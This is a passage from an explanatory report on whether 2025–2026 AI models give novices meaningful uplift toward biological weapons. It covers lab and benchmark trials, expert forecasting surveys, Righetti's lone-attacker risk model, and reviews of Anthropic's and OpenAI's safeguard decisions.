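Participants may have made some of the wrong choices because they gave the models too little information or ignored good advice. But the trial's researchers also noticed that the models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

Hand skill still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, and better advice about DNA from the models could not have prevented all of those failures. The reanalysis is good evidence that the trial overstated the importance of hand skill in cloning, but it covers only that task in detail, so it is much weaker evidence about cell culture or virus production.

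Rodriguez and colleagues also found that, on the same problems, models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models had made, and handled badly written questions much better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. If they are right, the original trial's result soon became outdated, because it depended partly on mistakes that developers have since corrected.

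The 2026 models performed less impressively on a harder benchmark, *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), which requires a complete cloning plan that a laboratory could carry out. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. It failed to solve 14 of 50 tasks that required a protocol, even with ten attempts at each. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment needed would have seen the mistakes.

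The two findings are compatible because participants in the trial had a list of 17 pieces of DNA and knew exactly what they had to build, which is much easier than designing a whole experiment. A 2026 model may therefore be reliable enough to prevent the most common mistake in the trial but still mislead a novice in a more realistic project.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. Their participants answered questions and completed design tasks from eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks and could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The laboratory trial offered the same models, so the choice of models probably explains little of the difference in results.

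The study had two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus AI, so that the researchers could compare each person's results with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the computer-based design tasks. Each typically did one task, with or without AI.

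With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, an increase by a factor of about 3.5. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 21 to 95, or 18% accuracy.

The novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets of problems. Among the results were these:

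| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long-form virology design | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given here |

On the VCT, novices with AI outscored the average virologist. The exception was the long-form design task. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for it, so participants did not have to find the crucial information, which is probably where a model would have helped most. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

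The study also had only ten participants, though each produced many answers, and some of them had experience testing language models, which a typical novice would lack. Neither weakness could easily account for a gain as large as the one on the VCT.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. Participants often checked the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. But a person who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may reject the good one. Novices with AI were right only about 45% of the time even when they were completely certain of an answer.

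### Why the results differ

How well novices did without AI explains only part of the difference. In the laboratory, AI raised the success rate in cell culture by about 14 percentage points, slightly more than the gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured. The risk ratio was only 1.25 because so many people succeeded without AI, whereas novices at a computer started from 5%. Odds ratios depend less on the starting rate, but the odds ratio for cell culture was about 1.8, still well below 4.16, and there was no gain in cloning.

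How novices present a problem to the model matters more. They can paste a benchmark question into a chatbot, but in the laboratory they had to notice and describe each problem themselves. They could also send the model a photograph, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Some people hardly used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

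More practice with the models might not have been enough, since participants who used them more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, although the data were too limited to rule out a benefit. During the trial, participants in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups found the work about equally frustrating, so the AI users' disappointment probably came more from the models' advice than from the difficulty of the tasks.

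A wrong answer on a benchmark loses one mark and does not affect the next question, but one wrong choice of DNA in a laboratory can waste every later step, however well the person carries it out. A model that usually gives good advice can therefore raise test scores a great deal without much increasing the number of people who finish a long procedure.

A chatbot cannot demonstrate a technique as a YouTube video can, but the cell culture result suggests that this did not always prevent the models from helping. They seem to have helped most with a task that required considerable manual skill but had well-documented procedures, and least with one that required them to analyse unfamiliar DNA sequences correctly.

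Neither trial provides much evidence on whether people with more training would gain more from AI. In the laboratory trial, prior biology experience did not noticeably change the effect of AI on participants' cell culture work, but the researchers had excluded anyone with much experience.

### Limits of a single trial

Luca Righetti of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was a senior author on the laboratory trial. He considers its result very informative but warns against treating it as conclusive. The result surprised most of the experts who had predicted the outcome and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The trial also showed how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. But it tested only one route to harm, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work. It could not show whether models help a team of experts design something new,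 and a trial of that would be much harder to run.

Righetti also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world. They could understate it because people may need longer than eight weeks to learn to use models well, and because other developers may build tools that make the models more useful. Participants also worked for hourly pay and a bonus and could not study the tasks outside the sessions, whereas a determined attacker could use a chatbot every evening. The trials could overstate the effect because participants had a working laboratory and suitable materials, so they did not face some problems that a model might be unable to solve. Several of these conditions affected both groups, so it is hard to predict how changing them would alter the difference between the groups.

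A more practical limit is the time a trial takes. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The results appeared almost nine months after Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, so waiting for them would have delayed either company's release by most of a year.

METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million for developing the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. People who could organise the trial were scarcer than money, since four staff had to work on it for more than a year. Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies apply to each new model between trials. Under this proposal, companies would have to develop safeguards before the trials showed a need for them. It also assumes that a company can tighten a model's protections after release,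 as Anthropic and OpenAI can.

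## Outside estimates of the risk of an epidemic

A trial can measure how many people succeed in a laboratory, but the risk of an epidemic also depends on how many people would try to cause one, what would stop them outside the laboratory and how far a virus would spread. No experiment can measure these, and there are few past cases, so outside estimates rest heavily on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, surveyed experts and forecasters twice. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, built a simple mathematical model while at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation.

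### The 2025 survey

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if language models had reached each of 13 capabilities by early 2026. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

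The median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the VCT, SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median estimate rose to 1.5%. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'.

The survey participants behind these medians disagreed widely about the steps that lead to an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used their answers to the survey's more detailed questions. Their estimates of how often a science graduate could rebuild a known virus differed by several orders of magnitude. Their answers on whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic clustered at two extremes, and Righetti thinks a few people misread the question. He also considered some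 estimates of how many people would attempt an attack unreasonably high. Participants may have thought more carefully about the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates than about these detailed questions.

The median expert also put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. This is slightly lower than the 1.5% for a high score on the VCT, even though making a virus is much closer to an attack than doing well on a test. Both medians are imprecise, and part of the difference could be because an AI that did well on the test might also help trained biologists. But the comparison suggests that the experts gave a lot of weight to a written test.

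The experts thought the risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and prevented users from getting round the safeguards, and if companies that make DNA to order screened their customers and orders. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 0.4% soon after the 1.5%, so readers could mistake 1.5% for the starting point. The 0.4% isn't an estimate of what Anthropic's or OpenAI's protections achieve, since neither company can oblige DNA manufacturers to screen orders or stop other developers from releasing their weights.

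### A condition that o3 had already met

The institute collected the forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team on the VCT until after 2030. To check, the institute worked with SecureBio to compare AI with five teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team in April 2025. Models had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

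The institute published the study on 1 July 2025, nearly six weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. *TIME* headlined its article *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*. The headline rests on the assumption that the experts would simply replace their 0.3% estimate with 1.5% when they heard about o3.

They might not have done so, for two reasons. First, anyone who expected AI to reach this level after 2030 would take its arrival by early 2026 as a sign that AI was improving much faster than they had thought, and might raise their estimate partly for that reason. Second, a forecaster who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition came true could not consistently give the condition more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

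The second reason is that people may think less of a test once a model has passed it. Before the result, an expert might have assumed that a model as good as a top team on the VCT would also be an excellent laboratory assistant. After seeing that o3 had passed but still made serious mistakes in practical advice, the expert could conclude that the test measured less than they had thought.

The institute told *TIME* that it planned to survey the same experts again. Its next survey used a different panel, so it can't show whether the original experts changed their minds. But the new panel first answered several months after SecureBio published o3's score, and its median for a similar event was again 0.3%. If informed people had generally accepted that the risk was now five times higher, the second median should have been much closer to 1.5%.

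### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Active Site asked the institute in August 2025, as its laboratory trial was ending, for predictions of the result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices in each group of the trial would complete all three core tasks.

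| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters came closest on both figures, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but when Parry and colleagues randomly resampled the data, the order stayed the same more than three quarters of the time.

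The virologists mainly overestimated how well the novices would do. They seem to have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole panel. The virologists were therefore at least as close as anyone else on the size of the uplift, which is what the companies' policies are about.

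The panel also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the panel answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, 10 of them superforecasters and none of them virologists, had a median of 0.18%. The middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so they also disagreed widely about the risk.

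Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's result. The panel had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no measurable difference. Even so, 30 of the 65 did not change their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, while 26 lowered it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and in the most accurate group it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

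The forecasters changed their estimates of the chance that novices could make a virus from start to finish much more than their estimates of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is reasonable if they thought most of the outbreak risk did not depend on novices using 2025 AI models. Their definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and their forecasts were for 2028, when models would be better.

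The answers were also closer together the second time. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result. People often move their answers towards the group's, whether or not the group is right, so the narrower range is not good evidence that the new median is more accurate.

Parry and colleagues then asked the panel how its forecasts would change if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got a different result. If 5% of the internet group and 25% of the AI group succeeded, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded, the median would be 1.3%. The first survey's experts gave a similar figure, 1.25%, when they imagined that half of non-experts could make a virus, so the two panels largely agreed on how much a real gain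 in laboratory ability would affect the risk.

The rise from 5% to 25% is a fivefold increase, the same as Anthropic's limit for significant additional risk. Forecasters thought that a result at that limit would mean slightly more than double the annual risk of an outbreak, an increase of 0.4 percentage points. This estimate is the closest anyone outside Anthropic has come to expressing its limit as a probability.

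The panel did not expect such a result soon. Its median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in one in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that models have often exceeded forecasters' expectations on benchmarks, and the first panel's estimate for the VCT was wrong by at least five years.

### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

Righetti's report sets out its reasoning about the risk as a chain of six inputs, whereas a survey gives a single number without showing how each person reached their answer. The report covers only attacks in which one person, or a very small group, makes a known virus and releases it to start an epidemic. It leaves out states, larger organisations, accidents and other kinds of biological weapon.

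The calculation is:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × success outside the laboratory × share who would try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Expected deaths are an average over many possible years. An event with a 1% annual chance of killing a million people gives 10,000 expected deaths a year, though in nearly every year nobody would die.

Righetti estimated the first four inputs separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. He then changed some of them to represent a more capable AI:

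| Input | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, or 40% with AI | 1%, or 11% with AI | 0.1%, or 1% with AI |
| Would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03, or 0.06 with AI | 0.01, or 0.02 with AI |

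For all three groups, he put the chance that a released virus would kill at least 10,000 people at 20%, and the death toll if it did at 2.5 million.

Righetti calculated the number of capable people by counting recent American graduates, estimating how many could afford the equipment, and scaling the result up to the world. This input has the best data. There are more than 100 times as many science graduates as people with biology doctorates, so even modest help for graduates could greatly increase the number of capable people.

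**Laboratory success.** The dispute over tacit knowledge affects this part of the calculation. The experts Righetti interviewed ranged from those who thought a biologist would struggle outside a narrow specialty to those who thought most novices could manage with online resources. His 1% estimate for graduates comes mainly from the first survey, combined with estimates of how long people would persist. He assumes that of those who put in one month of effort, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The median survey participant gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year.

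Most of the successful graduates would therefore be people who kept going for at least six months. Few people would persist that long, so an AI could raise the overall rate much only if it got novices through the work before most of them gave up. Anthropic's measure of uplift allows an attacker up to a year, but on Righetti's figures only about one in twelve of those who make a serious start would keep going for a year.

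**Success outside the laboratory.** An attacker must also obtain materials, set up a working laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus. Righetti estimated the chance of success by comparing several kinds of terrorism and crime, then adjusted it because anyone able to do the laboratory work would probably be unusually competent. For graduates, the result is 50% in the report's text, 26% in some tables and 33% in another. The tables also label this figure as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, although the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.

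**Willingness to try.** Very few people want to kill indiscriminately, and fewer still would choose a virus to do it. Righetti found about two cases in thirty years of a science graduate who might plausibly have pursued an epidemic if able to, or roughly 0.01 per million a year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents, which he also used for comparison, give a rate of about 0.1. He chose 0.03 for graduates and 0.3 for biologists, who are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed.

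A virus that someone could copy might not spread well among people today, an attacker might choose the wrong virus, and public health measures might contain the outbreak. Righetti estimated the chance of an epidemic by multiplying rough figures of 40%, 50% and 80%, and rounded the result of 16% up to about 20%. He relied mostly on private conversations with experts and withheld the details.

Studies of natural epidemics provide plenty of data on deaths, but the average death toll depends heavily on a few enormous epidemics. The estimate of 2.5 million deaths therefore has a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

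### From 0.15% to 1.0%

Righetti's main scenario requires two results from randomised trials. In one, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the whole laboratory procedure within three months by 10 percentage points. In the other, AI helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel appointed by the US national security community rates at 7 out of 9. In RAND's planning exercise, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

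In this scenario the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The ranges are very wide, with a 90% interval for the annual chance of 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to about 13% with it.

The central figures are easy to check by hand. Without AI, the table gives about 20,000 capable biologists, 52,000 capable graduates and 52,000 capable others. Multiplying each number by the share who would try gives annual chances of an attack of about 0.60%, 0.16% and 0.05%, or 0.81% in total, and a fifth of that is 0.16%. With AI, the three chances rise to 1.2%, 3.4% and 1.0%, and a fifth of their total is 1.1%. Both results are close to those from Righetti's computer simulations. Biologists account for about three quarters of the risk without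 AI, but graduates account for 60% of it with AI.

A step-by-step version shows where the increase comes from:

| Change, added to those above it | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.16% |
| 11% of graduates can do the laboratory work instead of 1% | 0.47% |
| The success rates of biologists and everyone else also rise | 0.69% |
| Graduates and everyone else become twice as willing to try | 1.14% |

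Only the first change comes directly from the laboratory trial in the scenario. It adds about 0.3 percentage points, a third of the total increase. Righetti added the other changes because an AI that could teach graduates would probably help other people too, and because an easier method might attract more attackers. These are sensible guesses, but a trial that found a 10-point rise would not show that they are right.

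The doubled willingness makes the largest difference, at about 0.45 points, mostly because many more graduates could also succeed. On its own it would add only 0.04 points, because so few could succeed without AI. Righetti's own tests show the same interaction. Expected deaths would be fewer than 10,000 a year if 10% of graduates could do the laboratory work and nothing else changed, and fewer than 33,000 if the only change were that one graduate in a million would try each year. With both changes, there would be more than 100,000.

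The second trial result, the good attack plan, does not separately change the numbers. Righetti kept the same success rate outside the laboratory, reasoning that AI's help with planning would roughly offset the lower natural ability of the extra people who reached that stage.

### The inputs that matter most

For science graduates without AI, the top of the 90% range is 4 times the bottom for both the number of people and the chance of an epidemic, 7 times for success outside the laboratory, 40 times for laboratory success, and 100 times each for willingness to try and deaths per epidemic. For biologists, the ratio is again 100 for willingness, but only 10 for laboratory success.

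Laboratory research can therefore narrow the estimate of one of the three most uncertain inputs, and better data on epidemics might narrow another. The estimate of willingness is the hardest to improve, because the public record misses people who gave up early or whom the police stopped quietly. Some experts told Righetti that the number of people in the United States who seek one particular toxin each year is more than 30 times the number of public cases. Intelligence agencies may know more, but forecasters can't check what they know.

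Righetti's estimate of an extra 12,000 deaths a year from an extra 0.85 percentage points of risk implies 12,000 ÷ 0.0085, or about 1.4 million deaths in each epidemic, but his input was 2.5 million. The most likely reason for the difference is that his headline figures are medians of the simulated results. When a few outcomes are very large, the median is well below the average. For example, if the number of deaths follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and its 90% range is 100,000 to 10 million, the median is 1 million but the average is about 2.7 million.

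Expected deaths are by definition an average. If Righetti's simulated results roughly follow the same kind of curve, their averages would be about four times their medians, and the AI scenario would add around 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. The higher figure depends almost entirely on the least likely and most severe outcomes, which nobody can estimate well. A cautious reader might prefer the median for that reason, but it is not the expected number of deaths.

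Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review the model and enter their own figures. The specialists included Kathleen Vogel, who has written sceptically about biological threats, and Rocco Casagrande of Deloitte and Gryphon Scientific, consultancies that worked on much of the companies' own testing. The group's median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and its median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The six specialists expected a much smaller rise in deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000. Individual answers varied so much that some people's 90% ranges did not overlap.

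The similar medians are weaker support than they appear. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates before giving their own, and the Forecasting Research Institute had recommended the superforecasters because of their answers in its first survey. Righetti had co-written the study of that survey and used its data to set several of his inputs. He describes the review as a trade-off, in which people get more information but may stay too close to the figures they have seen.

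### Three different events

The three sources produced similar starting figures for different events:

| Source | Event | Annual chance | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches the top team on the VCT |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, later 0.2% | 0.7% if a trial finds a rise from 5% to 25% |
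| Righetti | Attack by one person or a very small group, with at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% if 10% more graduates can make a virus and AI improves attack plans |

The second survey's definition is broader than the first's because it also counts outbreaks with fewer deaths if they do enough economic damage. All else being equal, a broader definition should produce a higher probability, so the identical medians could mean that the second panel was slightly less worried. But there was so much disagreement within each panel that the difference in wording probably had little effect.

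Accidents matter more because AI that helps novices should barely change the chance of a leak from a professional laboratory, so including leaks makes the relative effect of AI look smaller. Suppose that accidents made up half of the second panel's 0.3%. If a new trial result raised the total to 0.7% and left the risk of accidents unchanged, the risk of a deliberate release would rise nearly fourfold, from 0.15% to 0.55%, while the total would only slightly more than double. This may explain part of the difference between the second survey's increase and Righetti's sevenfold increase, which concerns only attacks.

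Righetti's estimate has a lower death threshold than the surveys' but covers far fewer possible causes. His 0.15% would leave about half of the surveys' 0.3% for accidents, states and larger groups. The figures are compatible, but that is almost guaranteed because each has a range spanning a factor of 50 or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four AI models estimate the risk of various disasters, including human-caused epidemics. One of the severity levels is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, a much lower dollar threshold than the second survey's. The models also estimate how the risk of an AI-related catastrophe depends on a general index of AI capability. Their first public forecasts, made in September 2026, concern conditions much later than those of the 2025 decisions, and all four models come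 from Anthropic or OpenAI. The dashboard is therefore more useful for tracking changes from now on than as outside evidence about Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5.

### From a capability threshold to a probability

Both companies define their thresholds by whether a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" help, not by the probability of an epidemic. To calculate that probability, someone has to estimate how much the model improves people's success and multiply by all of Righetti's other inputs. To base a decision on it, the company also has to say how much additional risk it would accept.

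Anthropic did not go nearly that far in its public statements. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in May 2025 that someone could try to make a dangerous virus and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". "Possible" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten million, and the outside estimates are attempts to measure that probability.

Righetti concludes that his main scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The extra 12,000 expected deaths are enough, although their value in his calculation, about $100 billion, falls short of the hundreds of billions the definition requires for economic damage. But the definition describes how bad an event would be, not how likely it is. An epidemic that killed 10,000 people would be severe harm whether its annual chance was 1% or 0.0001%. OpenAI's framework has no rule for combining the size of a harm with its probability,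 so Righetti supplied a sensible one of his own by using expected deaths.

The more important question for the decisions is whether the 2025 models met the conditions of Righetti's scenario at all. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster expected AI to raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, more than the 10 his scenario requires. The actual difference was −1.4 points, with a rough 95% interval from −10 to +7. The trial's three tasks were easier than his complete procedure, and it lasted eight weeks rather than the three months he allows. Even so, a 10-point rise in mid-2025 now looks unlikely, and the 1.0% figure is not an estimate of the risk from Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.

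If Righetti's inputs are right, an AI could substantially increase the risk of an epidemic through an effect too small for any trial so far to have detected. In the simple version of Righetti's calculation, each additional percentage point of graduates who can do the laboratory work raises the annual chance of an epidemic by about 0.03 percentage points. At 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, that is roughly 440 expected deaths a year. A rise from 1% to 3.3% of graduates would therefore add about 1,000 expected deaths a year, even if nobody became more willing to attack. A trial would need about 800 people in each group, ten times as many as Active Site had, to have a 90% chance of detecting that rise.

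*AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast from the blog Forecasting AI Futures, gives late 2025 as the median date by which AI could help novices to acquire and use biological weapons. A company that is unsure whether its model matches Righetti's scenario can estimate the probability that it does. If Anthropic had thought in May that Claude Opus 4 had a 10% chance of matching it, the expected toll of releasing the model without protection would have been a tenth of the scenario's 12,000 deaths a year, or 1,200. Avoiding even a small part of that toll would justify blocking a narrow range of conversations about biology. Righetti recommends targeted safeguards if AI reaches his thresholds, and gives classifiers like Anthropic's as an example.

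The main weakness of this argument is that it depends heavily on willingness to attack. If the true rate is a tenth of Righetti's estimate, the 1,200 falls to 120. If the chance that the model had reached the threshold was also 1% instead of 10%, it falls to 12, and the case for protection must then rest on the severe outcomes that a median leaves out. Both lower figures are within the range that informed people would defend.

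The calculation also attributes the whole increase in risk to one release. An attacker could use another model instead, so the protections on Claude Opus 4 would prevent only the harm for which Claude was better than the alternatives. None of the three sources estimates that share. Their figures describe the risk when capable AI is available from somewhere, so they are better evidence that developers in general should have had safeguards by mid-2025 than that safeguards should have started with any one of the three models. The VCT result that supposedly raised the risk fivefold came from o3, which OpenAI had rated below High.

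## How outside reviewers judged the decisions

In 2025 several outsiders closely read Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards and policies to examine how well the companies had reasoned about particular models. Estimates of the risk from capable AI cannot settle that question. The reviewers tested no models, so their reviews are good evidence about gaps and contradictions in the companies' arguments but weak evidence about what the models could do. Agreement between reviewers also counts for less than agreement between separate experiments, because the reviewers read the same documents.

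### Epoch AI's verdict on Claude Opus 4

Epoch AI published a review by Anson Ho and Arden Berg on 13 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic's decision. Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its ASL-3 protections.

These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic had claimed little. Ho and Berg thought the tests revealed only a limited amount, but enough to make the danger plausible. Anthropic would have needed better evidence to announce that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it had said only that it could not rule the danger out, and uninformative tests support that statement quite well.

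Ho and Berg also checked the tests against two objections from people who doubt that AI adds much risk. The first is that written tests do not measure manual skill. They thought sceptics somewhat overstated this problem, because expert virologists do not seem to consider manual skill much more important than the other obstacles. The second is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory. The tests hardly address this, although Anthropic's planning trial may have covered part of it. They accepted that both objections had some force but decided that neither ruled out the danger.

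Several other models from mid-2025 would probably have failed the same standard. Ho and Berg described OpenAI's o4-mini as about as capable as Opus 4, and pointed out that nobody knew how well it would do in Anthropic's planning trial. Their reasoning supports Anthropic's decision, but it also suggests that other developers should have done the same with comparable models.

Ho and Berg thanked Luca Righetti, and Seth Donoughe and Jasper Götting of SecureBio, for comments on the review. All three had produced some of the other outside evidence, so the review was not entirely separate from it.

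Ho and Berg also compared what eight developers had published about biological testing of their recent models:

| Developer | Biological tests reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten for Claude Opus 4, with more detail than any other developer |
| OpenAI | Four for o3 and o4-mini |
| Google DeepMind | Five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly multiple-choice |
| Meta | Some for Llama 4, with almost no detail |
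| xAI | None, though a draft policy mentioned four tests it had considered |
| Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek | None |

Of the four developers that reported tests, only Anthropic stated clear risk thresholds for individual tests. Its account of biological testing also grew from several paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4. OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini was shorter than the ones for o1 and o3-mini.

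The comparison makes it harder to tell why Anthropic acted first. Opus 4 may have been more dangerous than its rivals, or Anthropic may have tested more thoroughly. A developer that publishes no tests avoids having to explain worrying results. Ho and Berg point out that developers also have an incentive to test too little, because evidence of danger brings extra restrictions.

### The complaint about disclosure

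Four months later, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) measured the gaps in disclosure more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know to interpret a chemical or biological benchmark. Two of the researchers independently scored most of the tests, all three settled disagreements together, and they invited the companies to object before finishing.

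Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were partly met by at least one, and 7 were met by none. No report gave an example question, fully explained how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or described what result would prove the company's conclusion wrong. The last omission matters most for a precautionary decision, because unless a company explains what evidence would clear a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it is waiting for a specific result or has stopped looking.

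Individual tests scored lower than these totals suggest. Anthropic's best-documented benchmark at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and Google's met 5 of 19. But STREAM does not cover trials with human participants or red-teaming, so the comparison leaves out Anthropic's most important evidence.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that companies publish strong results and then declare a model safe without explaining why the results support that conclusion. He gave o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 as examples. He also called two of Anthropic's thresholds "absurd", including the limits for the planning trial, one of which may have been impossible to reach.

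Companies can reasonably withhold some details of their tests, because information about biological weapons might help an attacker and published questions can leak into training data. These concerns don't justify every omission. Reed and colleagues point out that a company can publish a single example, with sensitive parts removed, and keep the rest of a test private. STREAM also gives credit for withheld details if an outside party confirms them.

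Better disclosure might have strengthened the case for protection. Stein-Perlman objected mainly to companies' decisions to clear models. If he was right, Anthropic and OpenAI erred by applying their protections to some models too slowly, rather than by being cautious about Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent.

### Whether OpenAI's change of class followed capability

Stein-Perlman reviewed ChatGPT Agent the week after its release. He found that it performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, and he agreed that it might give novices meaningful help. But he thought OpenAI had not ruled out that o3 could do the same, and had never explained why o3 fell below its High threshold despite outscoring most virologists.

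He also noticed that OpenAI's argument for safety had changed. The company had argued that its earlier models lacked dangerous biological abilities, but for ChatGPT Agent it argued that its safeguards would stop people from using such abilities. A follow-up post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, describes the same shift at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Failures in refusals, monitoring or security matter much more under this argument, because the company no longer claims that the model itself is harmless.

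OpenAI said it assigned the new class because small improvements can add up. It describes ChatGPT Agent as part of the o3 family, with added tools for research, browsing and running code. SecureBio's testers had noticed a real but limited gain in research skill.

A larger improvement may have come earlier, with o3 itself. OpenAI tested o3 on an easier version of the VCT, in which a model picks a single correct answer, and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1. Reed and colleagues note that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on the harder version SecureBio recommends. The easier version could probably no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI had not ignored SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after the o3 report, but the test it used did not show the improvement in o3, which the company placed below High.

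The readiness of OpenAI's safeguards may explain the timing of the High label better than the scores do. In June, OpenAI wrote that it had already put early versions of its new safeguards on o3 and used the experience to improve its monitoring and human review. Its framework would not have allowed it to release o3 as a High model without adequate safeguards. By July, it had three months of practice with them. However, nothing published shows that OpenAI delayed the label until the safeguards were ready.

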